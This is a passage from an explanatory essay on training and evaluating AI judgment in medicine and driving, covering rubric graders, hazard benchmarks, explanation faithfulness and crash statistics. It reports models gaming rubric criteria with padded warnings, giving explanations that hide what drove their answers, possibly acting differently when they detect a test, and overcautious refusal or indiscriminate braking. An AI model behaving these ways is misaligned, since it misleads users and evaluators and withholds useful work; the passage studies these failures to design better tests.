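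Training with a better judge still produced answers that met the criteria better but were judged worse overall. The three strong judges preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of medical questions when they compared answers using the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without the criteria. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.1 points more complete than the original's, but 0.9 points less factually correct and 2.9 points less concise.

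Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what the criteria reward. About 90% of the criteria's weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to things it should avoid or get right. HealthBench has a similar but smaller imbalance, at 76% and 23%. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with the criteria weighted differently, so their evidence is a correlation. Their explanation is plausible, though, because it is much easier to list what a good answer includes than every way it could go wrong.

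This is a problem for anticipatory judgment, because the remedy for omissions is to add more criteria of the first kind. A model could satisfy them all by listing 20 possible causes of back pain, including cancer and kidney stones, with warning signs for each. The list would include the vital sentence, but the reader might well skip it after reading so many warnings that don't apply.

#### Making the grader harder to please

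The obvious correction is to penalise unnecessary warnings, using two versions of the same question as a control. In one, the person has only just hurt their back. In the other, a doctor examined them that morning, ruled out pressure on the nerves and told them which signs to watch for. A model that repeats the full list of warnings in both cases should lose marks in the second. Penalties should reflect the harm each mistake would do, so this one has to be smaller than the penalty for omitting a necessary warning. Otherwise the model will learn to give no warnings.

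Developers can also make the scores less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that a model can't earn marks as reliably with a fixed template. Developers need to test the judge too. *MetaRubric* (2026) examines whether judges still give credit for a criterion after researchers have removed the part of the answer that met it. If a judge gives credit for a warning about numbness that is no longer in the answer, a model can't learn to include the warning from that judge's scores. These methods can reduce gaming, but they don't add criteria that the experts forgot.

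#### Scoring by later outcomes

Patient outcomes can reveal what everyone forgot, because a patient's condition doesn't depend on how persuasive the answer was. But scoring individual answers by outcomes would work badly, because dangerous cases are rare. If one in 5,000 people who ask about a sore back has a dangerous kind of nerve compression, 100,000 conversations about sore backs would include only about 20 such cases to learn from.

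Those 20 cases would be more useful for checking the criteria. If most of the patients had first noticed a symptom that none of the criteria mentioned, physicians could add it, and if a common warning never helped anyone, they could give it less weight. Developers would need patients' permission to link conversations to medical records. They would also have to account for the fact that a good warning, like a nurse's call to the doctor, can change the outcome. Withholding the warning from some people as an experiment would be wrong, but developers could randomly assign two wordings that physicians consider equally good and compare how quickly people with the symptoms seek help.

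Outcomes are much easier to score for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. Suppose an agent has to delete old files and doesn't check for backups. Developers can run the task in a simulated company where, in some runs, a colleague needs one of the files a week later. An agent that deleted the only copy of that file would lose marks, however careful its report sounded. As with the children behind vans, the developers would have to decide how often the file is needed, and an agent that refused to delete anything should also lose marks.

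## Testing whether an AI system has acquired the judgment

A trained policy that slows beside a parked van may have learned to allow for a child hidden behind it, or it may only have learned to drive slowly everywhere, brake for anything large, or do whatever its grader rewards. The table lists six kinds of test, from the least to the most demanding. Each can rule out some systems that would pass without having the judgment, but none can rule out all of them.

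| Test | What a pass shows | Impostor that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | The system gives the answers that experts give | One that always gives the most common answer |
| Prediction before the hazard appears | It can respond without seeing the hazard | One that treats every scene as dangerous |
| Paired controls | Its response depends on what the control removes | One that has memorised a rule about that cue |
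| Unfamiliar hazards | It can respond to cues that its training left out | One that is careful only when it recognises a test |
| Silent running beside practitioners | It predicts well on live cases, while nobody sees its advice | One that picks up signs of the practitioners' own worry |
| Real outcomes | Using it reduces harm | One that reacts very fast and never anticipates |

### Sensitivity and threshold

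A test that counts only hits favours systems that act more often. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, avoids this by measuring sensitivity separately from the response threshold. Sensitivity is how well a system distinguishes scenes with a hazard from scenes without one, and the response threshold is how much evidence of a hazard it needs before it acts.

The theory assumes that the evidence varies from scene to scene along a bell curve, and that the curve for scenes with a hazard has the same width but a higher average. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

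*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false alarm rate. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is about 1.28. The expert in the earlier cost example took precautions in 90% of scenes with a hazard and 5% of those without, which gives a *d*′ of 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. A system with 95% hits and 90% false alarms has a *d*′ of 1.64 − 1.28, or about 0.4. Given one scene with a hazard and one without, the expert would pick out the hazard 98% of the time and the system only 60%, although the system has the higher hit rate.

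The usual measure of the threshold is −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2. It is about 0.2 for the expert and −1.5 for the system, and a negative value means acting on little evidence. Whether that is a fault depends on the size of the loss. In the cost example, with a loss of 1,000 units, the system's total would be 95,005 units and the expert's 15,085. With a loss of 20,000, the system's total would be slightly lower than the expert's. A low threshold can therefore be a sensible policy, but it isn't evidence of judgment.

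To apply this to driving, researchers have to decide what counts as acting, such as passing the van at least 5 mph slower than they would expect on a clear road. They also need scenes without a hazard, which many tests lack.

### Agreement with experts

The easiest test is to show a system cases that people have already judged and count how often it gives the same answer. The count means little unless it is compared with the score from giving the same answer every time. In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) showed 500 photographs of roads in Bangladesh to three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models were right about whether a photograph contained a major hazard 88.0% to 89.2% of the time. But 89.0% of the photographs did contain one, so a program that always answered yes would have done about as well without being able to tell which photographs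 contained a hazard.

The models also had to classify each danger as immediate or latent. The best model scored 12.4%, while always answering "latent" would have scored 80.8%. The model that did best at rating severity, with 61.2%, failed to recognise any of the 58 most severe cases. The models were small, and the labels came from four undergraduates looking at still photographs, so the results don't show how the best current systems compare with experienced drivers.

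#### Script concordance tests

Medical schools use a subtler measure of agreement, the script concordance test, in which candidates judge how a new piece of information should shift a clinician's judgment. A question might describe a patient with normal vital signs, suggest hourly checks, and then add that the patient has left lunch untouched. The candidate rates how much less or more appropriate this makes hourly checks, from −2 to +2. Experts often disagree, so the usual scoring gives partial credit for less popular answers. If six members of a panel of ten chose +1, three chose 0 and one chose +2, those answers would earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points respectively.

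*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* describes a collection of 750 such questions, with results from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 fully trained physicians. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the version published in 2025, which tested ten language models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%. The models matched or beat the students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents. The models chose the ends of the scale too often and tended to change their judgment when the new information should have made no difference.

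Those models are old, and the best systems of late 2026 may not do as badly. The overuse of extreme answers is also hard to interpret. A model that always moves in the right direction, but too far, has good sensitivity and uses the scale badly, which is much easier to correct than not knowing what matters. Researchers could score the direction separately to tell these two problems apart. Mild answers collect partial credit on many questions, so favoring them helps a weak candidate.

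These questions test something fairly close to the skill of the nurse who noticed that a patient had gone quiet. But the question states the change, whereas the nurse had to notice it. The scoring also relies on the panel's opinion rather than on what happened to the patient.

An average agreement score can also hide which kinds of questions a model and the experts agree on. In *Artificial intelligence advancements for orthopaedic clinical reasoning*, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the clinicians' consensus on 69.1% of questions, the best result of the three newer models, and did particularly well where the clinicians largely agreed with one another. Experts probably disagree more about latent hazards than the clinicians did on those questions.

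### Prediction before the hazard appears

A stricter test stops the recording before anyone could see the hazard, as Crundall did with human drivers. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, collected 523 driving clips that each contain a precursor cue, such as the car in front braking for something out of view. The cue typically appeared 1.6 seconds before the hazard. Each model received five frames from before the hazard was visible, named the likely danger and recommended an action. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 using reference answers. The table shows results for two of the seven small models, before and after training that included similar clips.

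| Measure | InternVL3.5-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Understanding the danger | 0.291 → 0.368 | 0.359 → 0.389 |
| Avoiding unsupported claims of danger | 0.098 → 0.162 | 0.043 → 0.261 |
| Recommending a suitable action | 0.504 → 0.832 | 0.595 → 0.807 |

The models' recommended actions improved far more than their understanding of the danger, where the gains were so small that they could be due to chance. Every clip led to a hazard, so the models may have learned only that it is nearly always right to slow down and stay in lane. Or, like the fire lieutenant, they may have learned something useful that they couldn't explain. Clips in which the car in front brakes for a red light would help to tell these explanations apart, because a model that had learned only to recommend slowing would treat them the same as the hazard clips.

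*What's Hidden Matters* (2026) has the same limitation. It trained vision-language models to infer hidden road users from camera images, and small models with this training did better than large models without it. But it used only the 1,250 scenes in which a hidden road user would most affect the car's plan, so the models never had to recognise that nothing important was hidden.

Comparisons with people also need care. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026), the best model scored 57% against a human baseline of 62.5%. The best human score was 65% with an animation and 56% with a collage of still frames, so the choice of format could nearly remove the gap between the model and people. The questions mostly tested whether they could recognize what was in the scene, which anticipation requires, and not anticipation itself.

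Researchers can also compare where models and people look. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that general models predict where people will look for an object even when it isn't there. A driver checking the gap beside a van is doing a similar kind of search, but researchers still have to test the models on moving scenes.

### Paired controls and controlled timing

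Testing on both dangerous and ordinary footage is an improvement. *Vision and Language* (2026) used about 34,000 frames of each to score a system that raises an alarm when a hazard develops. But the two kinds of footage came from different sources, so a system trained on them could learn to tell the sources apart. Paired controls avoid this problem. One driving model described earlier was trained without them and learned to brake indiscriminately.

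*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, November 2026) added control over timing. It inserts a hidden pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle into recorded traffic, on a path that will cross the car's. The researchers choose when it reaches the collision point and when it first becomes visible, so they can give the car one, two or three seconds to respond before a collision at the same place and moment.

A separate program then tries up to 1,316 manoeuvres to find out whether a car could have avoided the collision. The researchers label the scene reactive if at least one manoeuvre works after the hazard becomes visible, and anticipatory if one works only when the car is allowed to see the hazard earlier. A car that crashes in a reactive scene failed to take an available way out. To survive an anticipatory scene, a car usually has to be driving differently before the hazard appears.

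The next table gives results for 61 anticipatory scenes with pedestrians. The last column shows how far the car typically travelled in four seconds with the pedestrian removed.

| Driving program | Collisions | Collisions if the car could see through obstacles | Distance with no pedestrian |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Responds only to traffic it can see | 100.0% | 7.2% | 40.9 m |
| The same, but drives more slowly | 11.6% | 3.1% | 23.9 m |
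| The same, but imagines hidden hazards | 23.7% | 7.2% | 17.1 m |
| PDM-Closed, which compares several possible plans | 83.8% | 53.5% | 41.1 m |
| LatentDriver, a trained policy | 73.9% | 73.9% | 45.6 m |

The 100% in the first row is almost true by definition, because the researchers applied the labels using a car that drives in much the same way. The second and third rows are more surprising, because the program that was slow in general hit fewer pedestrians than the one that planned for possible hidden hazards, and also travelled further. With hidden vehicles instead of pedestrians, the slow program still had fewer collisions (11.1% against 16.0%), but it completed fewer of the tests safely (19.9% against 35.7%) and travelled less far. A test of anticipation therefore has to record where a car slows down, as well as whether it crashes and how far it gets. Removing the parked vehicles as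 well as the pedestrian would show whether the car was responding to the vehicles.

Changing the warning time revealed another system that only appeared to have the judgment. In the scenes with cyclists, PDM-Closed's collision rate fell as expected, from 59.1% with one second of warning to 5.5% with three. LatentDriver did worse with more warning. In 29 scenes it avoided the cyclist with one second of warning but hit the same cyclist with three. It was typically about a second ahead of the car used to set up the scene, so it seems to have passed the danger point before the cyclist arrived. Testing with only the short warning would have made this look like skilful avoidance.

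Ma and colleagues also trained LatentDriver on the successful manoeuvres. Its collision rate in reactive scenes was then 23.7%, compared with 78.4% after the same amount of training on ordinary driving alone. It covered less ground, but its collision rate also fell from 77.1% to 42.0% in a subset where it travelled at least as far, so the improvement evidently did not come only from driving more slowly. Because the scenes were reactive, the result shows that the policy reacted better, but not whether it learned to anticipate.

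### Unfamiliar hazards

A system that has memorised "slow beside parked vans" would pass every test that compares streets with and without a van. To detect this, developers can leave whole types of hazard out of the training data and use them in the test. For example, they could train a car on vans, buses and hedges, then test it with a ball rolling out of a gateway. Each new hazard needs its own control. The test should also include odd but harmless things, such as an inflatable snowman in a front garden, because otherwise a system that slows for anything unusual will pass.

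A result from Luo and colleagues gives a rough idea of how narrow such learning can be. Their models learned from pedestrian training to slow before parked vehicles, but they clearly didn't also learn to stop reliably at stop signs. Before any training on stop signs, AutoVLA's rate of correct stops rose from 10.0% before the pedestrian training to 21.5% after it, and ReCogDrive's rose from zero to 0.3%. This isn't a fair test of the judgment, because stopping at a sign is a matter of following a legal rule rather than anticipating a hazard.

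Computers can help find difficult cases. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri, 2026) describes a search for the hidden vehicle that would cause a car the most trouble even if the car responded as well as possible. The search excludes vehicles that the car would already have seen, since a driver who has just watched an empty side road needn't worry about a vehicle that could only have come from there. Remembering 20 frames instead of one ruled out about 18% of the hidden road users under consideration. The search found an avoidable collision in six of eight scenes. It generates new positions and movements for vehicles, but someone still has to think of new kinds of hazard.

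It's hard to know which cases are unfamiliar to a large language model. Its training data may include the Highway Code, thousands of accident reports and the test itself. Developers can write new cases after training, but they can't easily rule out that the training data included similar ones.

### Diagnosis is not anticipation

The most impressive medical results of 2026 mostly concern diagnosis. In October, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes the test, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system or a physician starts with a short summary and must request any further findings from a language model acting as gatekeeper. The scoring counts both diagnostic accuracy and the cost of tests.

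*의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly. Generalist physicians got 22% without reference materials and 36% with them. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) adds that the comparison left out specialists, who would normally handle the hardest cases, and that much of the improvement came from better underlying models. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

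This is a much better test than a multiple-choice exam, because a doctor who doesn't think to ask about a symptom never hears about it. Deciding what to ask is somewhat like deciding where to look on a street, but in the journal cases the patient is already ill and the task is to diagnose the illness. The system never has to decide whether to take a precaution for someone who will probably be fine. To test anticipation, researchers could take the records of hospital patients who deteriorated, cut them off 12 hours beforehand, mix them with the records of similar patients who recovered, and ask the system what might go wrong overnight and what to do about it.

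Another *Science* study, from April 2026, came a little closer to such a test. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), researchers gave an OpenAI reasoning model real emergency cases and graded its diagnoses at three points, from triage to admission. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) suggests that such models may be especially useful early on, when doctors know little about the patient. Researchers at Mass General Brigham found that models were good at naming the final diagnosis once the data were complete but struggled at the start of a case. Both could be right, since a model can do better than doctors at triage but worse than it does itself later in the case.

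Part of the April study tested decisions about managing patients, which are closer to choosing a precaution. The model scored 89% and physicians 34%. The blogger allenlimd objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the scoring gave points for 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary tests. A model that recommends everything would get nearly all the points, much as the program that always reports a hazard catches every real one.

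Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* handles this better because it also compares the models with a policy of escalating every patient. On 900 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of 20 models with 73.5, though its lead over the next four was too small to be reliable. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, scored −116.6, worse than escalating everyone. AI models wrote the reference answers, and some of them are also ranked, so the scores partly measure agreement among AI systems. The benchmark also set aside harder cases, which makes the models look safer than they are.

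### Are stated reasons evidence?

A car's language model can output the explanation that the car slowed because the van could hide a child, even if that possibility didn't affect the car's speed, so the explanation doesn't prove judgment. Human experts, too, can sincerely give a reason that didn't affect what they did. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to answer A on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

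A model's driving explanation may not depend on the image. Al Maruf and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave plausible answers about road scenes from the text of the question alone. This is easy to check by removing the image and seeing whether the explanation changes.

Scoring the quality of an AI system's explanations isn't enough to show that it has acquired the judgment, because a fluent model can write a good explanation that is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what produced the decision. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) specifies that it covers expressed reasoning, which is what the model writes down, so faithfulness has to be tested separately.

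Researchers can use paired controls to test a model's explanation, just as they can test a driver's. They can remove the cue named in the explanation, or change something not mentioned in it, such as the width of the street, and check whether the model's judgment changes as the explanation implies. An explanation that correctly predicts the effects of many such changes deserves some trust, regardless of how the model produced it. An explanation that fails is still useful as a warning that the model may have learned the wrong cue.

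A poor explanation also doesn't reliably show that an AI system lacks the judgment. The system could have tacit knowledge, as experienced nurses do, so a poor explanation should count against it much less than poor behaviour does.

### From tests to live cases

Good behaviour on a test doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in use. One technical cause is that a model that controls the car can get into situations that a test of its plans doesn't include, as AutoVLA's collisions showed. Similarly, human learners' scores on hazard tests have risen without a clear fall in accidents.

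A language model may also respond to signs that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish test conversations from real ones fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily act differently, but a developer can't rule it out. Newer models may be better at recognizing tests, and a medical question with one warning sign that seems planted is probably easy to identify as a test.

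Developers can make tests from real requests, with patients' permission, and include many in which nothing is wrong. They can also compare how often a model takes precautions in the test with how often it does so on matched cases in ordinary use. If it warns about nerve compression in 95% of test questions on back pain but only 40% of similar real ones, the test result is a poor guide to what patients get.

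Silent running goes further by using live cases. The system receives the same information as a nurse or driver, at the same moment, and stores its recommendation where nobody can see it, so the advice can't prompt transfers or extra checks that would later seem to confirm it. The practitioners should record their own estimates at the same time, so that researchers can compare them with the system's recommendations before anyone knows the outcome.

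The practitioners' actions still complicate the scoring, since a nurse's call may prevent the collapse that the system predicted. Reviewers who don't know what the system predicted can help by judging whether a precaution was reasonable given what the nurse could see. Cases where the system and the nurse disagreed are the most informative, especially those where the system predicted trouble and the nurse did nothing.

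A system could also do well by relaying the worry reflected in a nurse's charting, as CONCERN does. Researchers can check for this by removing the extra entries the nurse made out of worry and testing the system again.

Silent trials need to be large. At the Mayo Clinic's rate of intensive care transfers, 0.15% a day, researchers would need about 67,000 patient-days to see 100 transfers, and far more to compare how well the system predicts different kinds of deterioration.

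### Rare harm

The final test is whether people come to less harm when the system is in use. In hospitals, researchers can randomly assign wards to use the system or not, as the CONCERN trial did. For driving, they mostly compare crash rates, and deaths are so rare that comparing death rates takes an enormous amount of driving.

If a harm has probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials without it is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. For a small *p* this is close to *e*^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* trials without the harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is therefore about 3/*n*. A hospital that has used a system for 300 patients without a serious miss can say only that the miss rate is probably below 1%.

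Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this to self-driving cars in 2016. The rate for American drivers was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving car would have to drive 3 / (1.09 / 100 million) miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars travelling day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

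Even a good system might fail this test by bad luck. A car twice as safe as a human driver would have a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurred, the distance required would rise to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but companies update their software often and expand into new cities.

Less severe crashes provide evidence sooner. The best-documented comparison is by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. They compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 85% fewer that caused serious or fatal injuries (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). In Waymo's update to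 September 2025, which covered 127 million miles, the reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries was about 90%.

The company produced these figures itself, and the benchmarks depend on estimates of how many human crashes go unreported. But serious crashes are hard to hide, and the differences are too large for such errors to explain easily. The cars seem to be much safer than the average human driver on the roads where they operate.

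A low crash rate doesn't show how self-driving cars avoid crashes. The average for human drivers includes crashes by people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and a machine avoids those without anticipating anything. It can also watch every direction at once and react very quickly, which reduces the need for anticipation but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example of a child stepping out 17 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, a machine that began braking within 0.2 seconds would barely stop in time. If the child stepped out only 10 metres ahead, the same machine would hit them at about 34 km/h. If it had been travelling at 35 km/h, it would have stopped in under 9 metres.

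A crash in January 2026 shows the difference between reacting to a hazard and anticipating it. A Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica during drop-off, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison measures how well the car reacted, but not whether an expert driver would have been going 17 mph beside a double-parked SUV outside a school at that hour. American regulators opened an investigation that included whether the car had been cautious enough for the setting.

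Waymo could answer much of this from its own records, because its cars log their speed past every parked vehicle. It could compare their speeds on the same stretch of road at school drop-off time and on a Sunday, when traffic and parked vehicles are similar and no child is in view. This would show whether the cars slow down when a hidden child is more likely.
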